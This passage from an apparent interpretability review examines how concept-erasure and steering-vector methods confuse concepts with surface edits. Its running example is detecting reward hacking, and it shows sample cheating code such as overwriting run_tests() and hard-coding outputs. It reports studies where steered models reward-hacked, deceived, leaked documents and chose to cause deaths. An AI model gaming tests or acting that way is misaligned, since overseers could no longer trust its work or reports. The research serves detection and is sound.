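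Better erasure methods make such experiments more reliable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared iterative projection with mean projection and LEACE on three properties. For two of the properties, removing random directions hurt the main task more than iterative projection did, so the results gave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. The model also recovered more fully after these two methods when it was given the correct label.

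Erasing a direction at one layer may still leave the information available to later layers, where attention can copy it from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. For a localized edit, the remaining information matters most if the researcher erases only at the last token, because the activations at the edited tokens remain unchanged.

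### Removing more than the concept

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that erasing a concept can damage a model's performance even if the model doesn't use that concept. This happens because a probe for one label also picks up features of correlated labels.

They prove that a probe trained to detect a concept can also rely on task features, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose a concept and a task each contribute +1 or −1 along perpendicular directions, and the two agree on the examples that are hardest to classify. These examples lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept, but √2 from the boundary of one that uses both equally. Maximum-margin training therefore tilts the probe towards the task, and projecting out the probe's direction removes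 part of the task information too.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained each "clean" classifier only on texts with the same value of the concept, so that the classifier had no reason to rely on the concept. Removing the concept should have left accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Iterative projection reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers relied on the concept.

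Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the labels agreed on 80 percent of examples, Kumar and colleagues stopped when accuracy began to fall. By then the classifier had come to depend on the concept, and changing the concept in a text moved the predicted probability by about 25 points.

Using the difference in means instead of a probe doesn't prevent this, since that vector also includes correlated features. In the *HACKTRACE* runs with editable tests, cheating runs changed the test file about 84 percentage points more often than honest ones. A difference vector for cheating would therefore contain about 0.84 times whatever changing the file adds to the activations, and erasing the vector would also remove much of that.

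### Keeping one label while erasing another

Later methods use labels for both the unwanted concept and the task. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) fit a direction for each at the same time and require the two directions to be perpendicular. They erase a direction only if it predicts the unwanted concept better than guessing does, and better than it predicts the task.

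One of their tests used a localized edit as the unwanted concept: a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The task was again to detect contradictions. They trained BERT only on sentences without the marks and then applied several erasure methods. Theirs was the only one that did not reduce accuracy, and the others reduced it more when the marks were more strongly correlated with contradictions. However, when BERT had trained on sentences with and without the marks, their method did no better than LEACE, perhaps because BERT had mixed the two features.

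With perfect aliasing their rule would erase nothing, because no direction can predict one label better than the other.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, instead add a condition to LEACE. Let v₁ be the difference vector for the label to erase and v₂ the one for the label to keep. For labels with two values, their projection P must satisfy

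P v₁ = 0 and P v₂ = v₂

A linear map P can erase one difference vector and leave another unchanged only if the two vectors point along different lines. For the `run_tests()` pairs, "contains the edit" and "cheats" have the same difference vector v, so Pv would have to equal both 0 and v.

When the labels differ, the extra condition can help a frozen model. The 2025 paper tries to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, one extra point on a scale of factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. The multiplier fell to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after the new method, and both removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, the new method raised the multiplier from 15.7 to 24.3, so it doesn't simply preserve the original behaviour. It also sometimes fails in middle layers,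 where researchers usually build difference vectors.

The paper also proves that if two projections erase the same direction, a linear probe retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. The extra condition therefore can't improve such a probe's chance of finding the concept.

He and colleagues studied the trade-off in the β table using chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the signs of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with one. A collapsed lung was visible in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so β was about 0.77.

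After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73. As expected from the table, most of the loss came from distinguishing images with both a collapsed lung and a tube from images with neither, where the AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.61 for a linear classifier and 0.77 when nonlinear classifiers were also allowed.

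Their alternative estimates the tube's direction separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, then erases both estimates. This raised the AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.87 and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE had. Null edits apply the same idea to honest answers. But estimating the directions separately requires examples of all four combinations of the two labels, and rare combinations give poor estimates. In these data, only about 100 images per fit had a tube without a collapsed lung. In the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the alternative had little advantage over LEACE.

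### A gender direction that travelled to French

Fabien, then at SaferAI, reported a study on the Alignment Forum that used very localized edits. The sentences in each pair differed only in gender, as in "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The study aimed to find a direction that represents gender in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

The method runs the model on both sentences and replaces one sentence's component along a candidate direction with the other's. If the direction contains all the gender information the model uses, the output should switch to match the other sentence's gender. The method uses gradient descent to search for the direction that best produces this switch. The study also projected directions out and measured how much this narrowed the difference between the outputs for the two sentences.

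Training used simple sentences such as "She took" and "He took", followed by "her" or "his". The direction also worked on French sentences and on harder English ones, such as "Arden loves to dance, but", where the model has to infer a pronoun. Ordinary probes did poorly on these. The French result is good evidence that the direction encodes more than the English words "he" and "she", since the French sentences don't contain them.

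Fabien acknowledged that the score had no penalty for a direction that captured more than gender, and used sentences about politics and facts as controls. According to a later note on the post, the method worked much less well on web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, although erasing the difference in means still worked reasonably well. Erasing the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

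The original sentences followed five handwritten patterns for training and 11 for testing, so success on new patterns, and even in another language, was not enough to predict success on ordinary text. Searching for the direction with the largest effect may also pick up quirks of a few patterns that averaging would dilute. But automatic swaps are noisy and may leave other clues to gender in the text, so the weaker result doesn't show that the original direction was unrelated to gender.

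### Letting a person choose what to erase

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) separated two concepts even though their labels coincided on every training example. They trained classifiers on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested the classifiers on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses.

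Their method, called SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to break activations into many features. It has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person inspect the texts on which each feature is active and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features that the person considers irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

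For the small model Pythia-70M, the researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. For Gemma 2 2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, where 50 percent for gender means the predictions carry no information about gender.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
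|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The original classifiers had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, they predicted profession as accurately as classifiers trained on balanced labels. The retraining still used only male professors and female nurses, but the classifiers could no longer rely on the erased gender features.

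This is consistent with the algebra of perfect aliasing because the person adds information that the labels lack. A feature's activity on other texts can show that it responds to women in general rather than to nursing. The researchers needed no additional labels, but they needed a large collection of other texts in which gender and profession vary separately, and autoencoders that had learned features for each.

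Someone could examine the `run_tests()` vector in the same way, by listing the features that differ most between the two sides. A feature active on any mention of tests would be easy to reject. A feature active whenever code replaces a test function would be harder to judge, since it could represent either cheating or a common programming pattern. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that people may label the same feature differently. Gender and profession are also much easier to tell apart than cheating and the code that carries it out.

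## Steering tests that hold the vector fixed and change the setting

Steering results are ambiguous in the same way as erasure results. If adding the `run_tests()` vector makes a model cheat more often, the cause could be the concept, the wording of the added line, or the line's position at the end. Researchers usually also try adding a random vector of the same length, and attribute the effect to the named concept if their own vector has a larger effect.

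Doing better than a random vector is an easy test to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with any given direction. In the worked example, v has a cosine of 3/3.20 ≈ 0.94 with the wording part t. Even if t alone were changing the behaviour, v would push about 60 times as far along t as a random vector of the same size. Beating a random vector only rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have worked, and even the vampires-versus-werewolves placebo did better than a random direction.

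A more informative test keeps the vector fixed and changes the situation, so that the concept and the confound predict different results.

### Reassigning the answer letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran such a test on vectors for social norms, using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Each contrast pair kept the setting and behaviour fixed and changed a detail such as the person's role. The prompt then listed three options, A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:". They read activations at the last token, about three quarters of the way through the layers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built three vectors per model: from taboo to normal, from taboo to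 expected, and from normal to expected.

Roles and places vary from pair to pair, so their wording should mostly average out. The upcoming answer is a confound, because in every pair for the taboo-to-expected vector, the correct letter is A on the taboo side and C on the expected side. These pairs therefore can't separate "towards expected" from "towards C".

To separate them, Gao and colleagues froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. Suppose A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the taboo-to-expected vector encodes the meaning, adding it should raise A relative to B. If it encodes the letters, it should raise C relative to A. Let Δs be the change that steering makes to the log of a letter's probability. The two effects are then

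meaning effect = Δs(letter that now means the target) − Δs(letter that now means the starting label)

letter effect = Δs(target's old letter) − Δs(starting label's old letter)

The table gives averages over the models and vectors, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length.

| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
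| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

After every reassignment, steering affected the old letters more than the meaning. In two cases the meaning effect was negative, so on average steering towards a label made the model favour the starting label's letter.

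We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much the letters and the meaning each contribute. Suppose steering adds L to the lead of the target's old letter and M to the lead of the target's meaning. With the original letters, both act on the same answer, so the total should be L + M. In each of the last three rows, two labels swap letters and one keeps its own. The letter part cancels out of the meaning effect when averaged over those rows, because it subtracts L for the vector whose two labels have swapped letters and adds L/2 on average for each of the other two vectors. The meaning part cancels out of the letter effect in the same way. The averages therefore give L ≈ 3.63 and M ≈ 0.92, and their sum, 4.55, is close to the measured 4.63. By this estimate, about four fifths of the original effect came from the letters and one fifth from the meaning.

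The pattern probably doesn't come from models failing to understand the new letters. Without steering, each model's average accuracy across the assignments was between 47 and 51 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The pattern also held when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six assignments.

The vectors could also have encoded the option's place in the list, since C was always in the third row. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the meanings, the row order and the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) independently, which gave 108 combinations. The symbol mattered more than the row in all four models. Replacing the letters also weakened the effect considerably. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. The vectors seem to have encoded those particular letters more than a general idea such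 as "the third option".

### Where the letters enter the vector

The prompt lists the options after the scenario, so a vector read at the end of the scenario can't encode a letter assignment. When Gao and colleagues took their vectors from that earlier token, the letter effect fell by 98.3 percent, from 0.218 to 0.004. These figures are changes in probability and aren't comparable with those in the table. Restoring the vectors' original length didn't bring the effect back. The meaning effect, already only 0.017, also fell to 0.007, so reading earlier removed the confound but didn't produce a vector that could steer judgements about norms.

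Which effect was larger also depended on the layer. With all vectors scaled to the same length, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.06 halfway through the model. Three quarters of the way through, at the layer the main experiment used activations from, the letter effect was larger by 0.24.

Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the vector that changes the answer. For each training prompt, they computed the gradient of one letter's score minus another's, which is the direction in activation space that most increases the model's preference for the first letter. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90 percent of these gradients. The part of the norm vector in the subspace these directions span has 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length, but adding it alone retained 96.3 percent of the letter effect. Adding the rest of the vector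 retained 1.0 percent.

This concentration is partly expected. For small changes, steering alters a letter's lead by the dot product of the vector with the gradient, so only the part of the vector near those gradients can alter it much. A vector that tracked the meaning perfectly would show the same concentration, since the model has to express the meaning by choosing a letter. The decomposition shows that most of the vector's length has almost no effect on the answer, but the test with reassigned letters is needed to show what information the active part carries.

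For comparison, Gao and colleagues averaged the gradients for the relevant letters and scaled the result to the length of the norm vector. This vector encodes a preference for one letter over another and uses no contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, yet its letter effect was 0.417, almost twice the norm vector's 0.215. In an ordinary steering test with the original letters, it would probably have looked like an excellent vector for social norms.

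### When the effect follows the meaning

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the meaning effect over the 108 combinations was larger than the letter effect, 2.20 against 1.55. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the vectors followed the letters in the other three models but not in Qwen.

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of short action descriptions labelled bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger under all five reassignments. This may be due to the choice of layer rather than the task. For three of the four models, Gao and colleagues used a layer about halfway through the model on this dataset, and at that depth the meaning effect was also larger on NormBank.

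They then tried to remove the confound by extracting a vector under each of the six letter assignments, averaging the six and restoring the original length. The meaning effect was now larger than the letter effect in every model except Mistral, where the letter effect was still larger by 0.17. With the original letters, the averaged vector's effect was 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the ordinary one. This is close to the 1.23 predicted by the estimate above, since averaging removes the letter part and leaves 0.92, and restoring the length multiplies that by about 1.34.

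When the models answered with the label words instead of letters, the balanced vector had the larger effect, 3.91 against 2.85. Choosing the vector with the larger steering effect on the original letters would therefore have meant keeping the worse one. However, neither vector improved the models' judgement of which of two matched situations deserved the more favourable label, perhaps because both push every answer in the same direction.

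Gao and colleagues also retested the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues in two Llama 2 models. The hallucination and refusal vectors kept between 94 and 110 percent of their effect when the answer letters A and B were swapped, so they did not depend on a fixed letter. Despite passing this test and strongly favouring refusal in multiple-choice questions, the refusal vector did not increase refusals when the models wrote their own answers. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophantic choices, but it raised the sycophancy of written answers by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

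### Comparing a vector with its competitor

A vector can also encode something broader than its name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In one prompt of each contrast pair, they named and defined a framework and asked the model to use it to decide a moral dilemma. In the other, they asked only for a decision and the reasons for it. The added instruction therefore both calls for an ethical framework and specifies which one.

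A random vector encodes neither of these. Suppose the Kantian and utilitarian vectors each raise the amount of Kantian reasoning by 0.2, while a random vector leaves it unchanged. The Kantian vector then beats the random one by 0.2, even though it is no better than the utilitarian vector at producing Kantian answers. Xu and Sun therefore use the competing vector as the control, which they call the competing-target test. A separate language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. If Y_K(v) is the Kantian score under vector v and Y_U(v) the utilitarian score, the pair's specificity is

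½ · [Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)]

They average specificity over both frameworks because one vector may push harder towards ethical reasoning in general, which would inflate specificity for one framework and reduce it for the other. Averaging largely cancels these two errors.

Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.08, as the smallest useful specificity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B on eight held-out dilemmas. Asking for a framework in the prompt gave a specificity between 0.74 and 0.98, because it raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. The vectors stayed below 1/12 in all three models, at every recipe and strength tested. With 24 more dilemmas included, the main recipe's average specificity was 0.021, 0.012 and 0.001. In Qwen, a third of the matched answers under the two vectors were identical.

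However, Xu and Sun added these vectors at no more than a sixth to a half of their natural length, which is the length of the average pair difference. At those strengths the vectors barely changed either score, so their effects could hardly differ. The results at higher strengths are more informative. At the natural length, the specificity was still only 0.02 or 0.03. At twice that length, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo. The OLMo result is above the threshold, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score in that model, the Kantian vector more than the other, and the quality of the answers fell.

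The scoring is another weakness. A second model's scores also indicated that the vectors were not specific, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34. The identical answers don't depend on any scorer, though most of Qwen's were the same answers it gave without steering.

### How much of a vector is specific

The similarity of the two vectors explains much of this result. They can be split into a shared component s and a specific component d:

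v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2. If both vectors have length r and their cosine is c, then ‖v_K − v_U‖² = 2r²(1 − c). Since d is half of that difference,

‖d‖ / r = √((1 − c)/2)

At a cosine of 0.875, the specific component is √(0.125/2) = 0.25 times as long as the whole vector, and the shared component is 97 percent as long. If effects grow in proportion to the vector's length, the pair's specificity is also a quarter of that of an equally long vector pointing entirely along d. For example, if that vector's specificity were 0.4, the pair's would be 0.1.

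Xu and Sun measured average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, which give factors of 0.28 to 0.22. To find out what the shared component represents, they built a vector from an instruction to apply an ethical framework without specifying which, and a second from an unrelated paragraph as long as the framework definitions. The shared component was closer to the first vector than to the second, and steering with the second changed neither score. The shared component therefore seems to represent mainly a request for some ethical framework.

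Removing it helps only partly. At its natural length, the specific direction recovered about 10 percent of the specificity that prompting achieved, no more than a random vector as long as the full framework vectors. At several times that length, it recovered between 25 and 40 percent before the answers deteriorated too much. Xu and Sun also replaced the activations of the last prompt token at every layer with those from a prompt that named a framework, which recovered at most 2 percent. The model probably keeps attending to the instruction's tokens as it writes, and a vector read at the last token can't replace them.

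Some vectors do pass the test. Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and the cosines between the two were 0.2 to 0.5. The formula then gives factors of 0.63 to 0.5, at least 1.8 times as large as for the ethical frameworks. At twice its natural length, each tone vector moved the answers towards its own tone, with a specificity of 0.28 in Llama and Qwen and 0.22 in OLMo. Prompting was much more specific, at 0.69 to 0.95. Still, a vector made by contrasting instructions can be specific when its competitor is sufficiently different.

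### Sentence vectors that steer pictures

A vector's effect is harder to attribute to the edited words if the vector also steers image generation. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* takes vectors from sentence pairs, such as one about a happy chef and a sad chef, and adds them to image tokens. This is possible because its three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, generate both text and images with the same weights.

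A separate model compares the steered picture with an unsteered one for the same prompt and picks the one that shows more of a quality, such as happiness. The question sometimes asks for the opposite quality, here sadness, so the model can't do well just by picking the picture that looks altered. The study averages the success rate over a range of strengths and divides it by the rate for a vector built in the medium under test. A ratio of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the one built in that medium. The averages below cover three ranges of layers in each model.

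| Concept | Sentence vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Old or young | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Dirty or clean | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Some ratios exceed 1 because the native picture vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid were weak. In UniAR, where the native vectors worked well, the sentence vectors still recovered 84 percent of the effect on pictures at the middle layers. A vector that encoded only the forms of the words "happy" and "sad" should not change a face in a picture. So for seven of the eight concepts, editing the end of a sentence produced a vector that encodes at least some of the word's meaning.

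The pairs about left and right came from the same kind of template, but their vectors barely steered text either, so a small edit that names a concept doesn't guarantee a vector that can steer text toward it.

Transfer can also show that a vector represents more than its name suggests. The study built a vector for formal language from pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it to pictures produced suits, neatly stacked laundry and plainly typeset menus that were not in the prompts. A vector from English sentences and their French translations added mansard roofs and vintage cars, and made people look more feminine. These effects go well beyond wording, and beyond formality of language or the choice between English and French. Happy, clean and peaceful scenes are also all pleasant, so a competing-target test could check whether the vector for cleanliness makes faces look happier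 too.

The study's use of random vectors is more convincing when it tests for a particular side effect. A vector built from sharp and pixelated pictures made UniAR's written descriptions vague and short. One description of the view from a window was 36 words long, compared with 65 without steering. Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words, so general disruption can't explain the shortening.

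Vectors with similar effects can point in different directions. At the middle layers of UniAR, the happiness vectors from sentences and from pictures had a cosine of 0.47. In Emu3.5 their cosine was only 0.09, yet each steered the other medium about as well as that medium's own vector did. So a low cosine between two "cheating" vectors would not by itself prove that one of them fails to encode the concept.

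### A claim about who grades the answer

The 2026 forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports much broader effects from a small edit. The researchers built a vector from 270 contrast pairs in Qwen3.6 27B, an open model. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but one adds a note that a script will check the answer, and the other adds a note that a person will evaluate it. The researchers varied the wording of the notes and read activations at the last token of the prompt, which was the same in both prompts.

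Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause a death in a simulated scenario. It also sought power and killed more often in text adventure games. On a test of common misconceptions, it more often gave answers it had identified as false in its reasoning. It became less agreeable in conversation. Steering towards the person mostly had the opposite effect.

But in some settings the effect reversed. Steering towards the script slightly reduced blackmail in another scenario and made the model less deceptive in the games. Steering towards the person increased sycophancy and cheating on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The researchers suggest that the model behaves like a different character when it expects automatic grading. They doubt that it is merely guessing what the grader will reward, since there is no reason a script would reward killing.

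Effects this far from the content of the notes make it unlikely that the vector encodes only words like "script" and "person", but they don't show that it encodes automated grading. A commenter on the post pointed out that the notes also differ in what the grader rewards. The script checks whether the answer is correct, while the person judges its overall quality. To separate these two differences, the commenter wrote notes for all four combinations of grader and criterion.

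| | Checks correctness | Rates quality |
|---|---|---|
| Script | MC | MQ |
| Person | HC | HQ |

The original pairs contrast only MC with HQ, so the grader and the criterion are perfectly aliased. With the average activations for all four combinations, the commenter could compute a vector for each:

grader = ½ · [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

criterion = ½ · [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The grader and criterion vectors sum exactly to MC − HQ, the original contrast. Their cosines with the post's vector were 0.66 and 0.76, so what the post calls automated grading reflects being marked right or wrong about as much as being graded by a machine. A contrast between machines and people with no grading involved had a cosine of 0.54 with the post's vector. The vector for adding a note about grading had a cosine of 0.00, as we would expect if the content the two notes share cancels.

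The commenter then removed each vector's component along the other and steered with what remained. The table shows how much each result changed between steering away from the script side and steering towards it. The first two columns give the change in the share of runs with harmful behaviour, at a strength of 0.1. The last two columns use a strength of 0.3, and the third column gives the change in a reward-hacking score.

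| Vector | Causing a death | Leaking documents | Reward hacking | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and criterion together | +0.34 | +0.16 | +27 | −0.085 |
| Grader only | 0.00 | 0.00 | +22 | −0.044 |
| Criterion only | +0.22 | +0.42 | +5 | −0.038 |
| Random | +0.06 | −0.16 | −3 | +0.004 |

The commenter concludes that the criterion drives the harmful actions, while the grader drives reward hacking, truthfulness and personality. The result for reward hacking is clear. For truthfulness, both vectors had about the same effect at this strength, although the grader's was larger at 0.1. The results for harmful actions seem noisier, since even the random vector had an effect of −0.16 on leaking. At a strength of 0.3, the leaking rate was 0.94 when steering in one direction along the same random vector and 0.48 in the other. A single random vector is a poor baseline for these scenarios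 because another one might have produced a large change in the direction the researchers expected.

In another control, the researchers tested whether the harm came from steering towards a script or away from a person. They compared prompts without a note to prompts that announced a human grader. Steering towards the human grader with this vector also reduced harmful actions, but steering away from it did not increase them. The results in the text games were less consistent. The researchers attribute the harm mainly to steering towards the script, which is plausible, although "no note" is not a clear opposite of human grading.

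Another vector, built from prompts with no note and prompts announcing a script, had a cosine of about 0.8 with the human-grader vector when both pointed towards the note. By the formula for competing vectors, the specific component is then only about 0.32 times as long as either vector. The original pairs contrast the two notes directly, which removes the shared component and leaves the part that distinguishes a script from a person. They therefore suit the question better than two separate comparisons with a prompt that has no note, but they cannot separate a script from the correctness check that always accompanies it.

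In early experiments, the researchers changed the prompts instead of the activations and got results consistent with those from steering. They agree that they still need to steer with vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as anxious and relaxed. The commenter did not steer with the anxious-relaxed vector, but found that it is almost perpendicular to the grading vector, with a cosine of −0.006. Perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects, as the happiness vectors in Emu3.5 do.

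## Pair sets that separate the concept from the edit

In the `run_tests()` pairs, every answer that cheats also touches test code, and no other answer does. A researcher can separate cheating from touching test code by adding answers that touch it honestly and answers that cheat without touching it.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the grader checks only that `largest([3, 9, 4])` returns 9. Each answer starts with the same correct five-line function as before and ends with one of these lines:

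| | Leaves test code alone | Touches test code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | `print("done")` | `assert largest([1, 2]) == 2` |
| Cheats | `largest = lambda nums: 9` | `def run_tests(): pass` |

The `assert` line adds a correct test. The `lambda` line hard-codes the expected output by replacing the function with one that returns 9 for any list. The harmless `print` line gives the plain solution an added last line too, so position and most of the difference in length now cancel.

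Let b be the average activation for plain solutions over many exercises. Adding a correct test changes this average by t, and hard-coding the output changes it by c. (Earlier, t covered all of the edit's wording. Here it covers only the effect of touching test code.) Overwriting the tests does both, and the combination may have a further effect q, the interaction. The four averages are

plain solution: b

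correct test: b + t

hard-coded output: b + c

overwritten tests: b + c + t + q

The naive pair, overwritten tests minus plain solution, gives c + t + q. But the four averages also allow two comparisons between cheating and honest answers within the same column of the table:

overwritten tests − correct test = c + q

hard-coded output − plain solution = c

Their average is c + ½q, which no longer contains t. Similarly, the average effect of touching test code is t + ½q. These two average effects add up to the naive vector, as the grader and criterion vectors did.

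*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses the same design but codes each factor as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1. The interaction cancels from the averaged effects in Lu's equations, but the vectors are identical under both codings. Lu's effect is an average over both columns, so it already includes ½q, whereas c is the effect in one column only.

### A worked example

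The interaction matters because the two cheats may have little in common inside the model. Suppose both activate a general direction for cheating, g, and each also has a part of its own, s₁ for hard-coding and s₂ for overwriting tests. Then c = g + s₁ and q = s₂ − s₁, so the averaged effect is

c + ½q = g + ½s₁ + ½s₂

Suppose g, s₁, s₂ and t are all perpendicular to each other, with invented lengths of 1 for the first three and 3 for t. The table gives each vector's score for the three other answers, relative to a plain solution.

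| Vector | Correct test | Hard-coded output | Overwritten tests | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pair | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.30 |
| Averaged cheating effect | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The naive vector scores an honest test far higher than a hard-coded answer. The averaged vector gives both cheats the same score and does not respond to the honest test. Its cosine with g is also higher than the 0.71 of each comparison it averages.

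These numbers don't account for the wording of individual lines. For example, the word `lambda` still occurs only in cheating answers. If each line has an unrelated token component of length 2, the averaged vector also gains a component of length 2, and its cosine with g falls to 0.43. With 16 unrelated wordings per cell, the cosine rises to 0.76. Researchers therefore still have to vary everything that the design doesn't cross.

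Correctness is also still a confound, because only the hard-coded answer is wrong for other lists. The averaged vector therefore contains half of whatever the model encodes about a faulty solution. The researcher could start all four answers from the same faulty function, but then only the cheats would pass the grader, so cheating would coincide with passing. To separate the two, the researcher would need cheats that fail, such as a misspelt `def run_test(): pass`, and honest answers that pass. Cheating and a working solution also occur together without the researcher arranging it. Jiang and colleagues found 150 runs with read-only tests in which the model took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

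### A crossed design on real activations

Lu used the design to test whether a "correctness" vector represents correctness or the model's judgement of its answer. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, picked a right one and a wrong one, and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept only questions on which the model was confident in both judgements. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the follow-up question.

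Lu built an ordinary difference vector from right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it in the other, using only right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the vector tended to rank the wrong answers above the right ones, with AUROCs for that ordering between 0.567 and 0.874.

Averaging over the four cells did not fix this. On the same conflicting answers, the self-judgement vector predicted the model's opinion with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928, but the correctness vector predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441, all below chance. The correctness vector was also below chance on new questions from its own subject in seven of eight cases.

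One possible reason is that the two directions are not perpendicular. The averaged effect contains none of the other factor, but a detector computes a dot product, which the other factor can still change. If g and t have a cosine of 0.5 in the worked example, the averaged cheating vector gives an honest test 1.5 points, the same as a hard-coded answer. The vector is still a good estimate of what cheating adds to an activation. To use it as a detector, the researcher should also correct for the spread of the data or remove the test-touching vector's direction.

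### Filling the cells

Some cells are rare in natural data. In Lu's tests with multiple-choice questions, one balanced set had only 13 right-but-rejected answers and another had only 4. In *HACKTRACE*, a thousand cheating runs with editable tests would yield only about 18 answers for the hard-coding cell. The read-only runs contain many more, but their prompts differ, which would add a confound.

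Researchers also need separate labels for the concept and the edit. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, checks for edits to the test files and separately holds back 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten. Hard-coded answers will probably fail the held-back tests, but an honest solution with a bug can fail them too. Khalifa and colleagues therefore don't accept failure on hidden tests as proof of hacking. Their judge looks in the code for values copied from the visible tests, or for fixed return values that could not work in general.

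A definition can also leave one cell of the design empty. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, whatever its outcome, but does not count reading them. This makes sense for a policy that forbids such edits, but it means that no answer that changes the tests can be labeled honest, so these labels could not support a crossed design.

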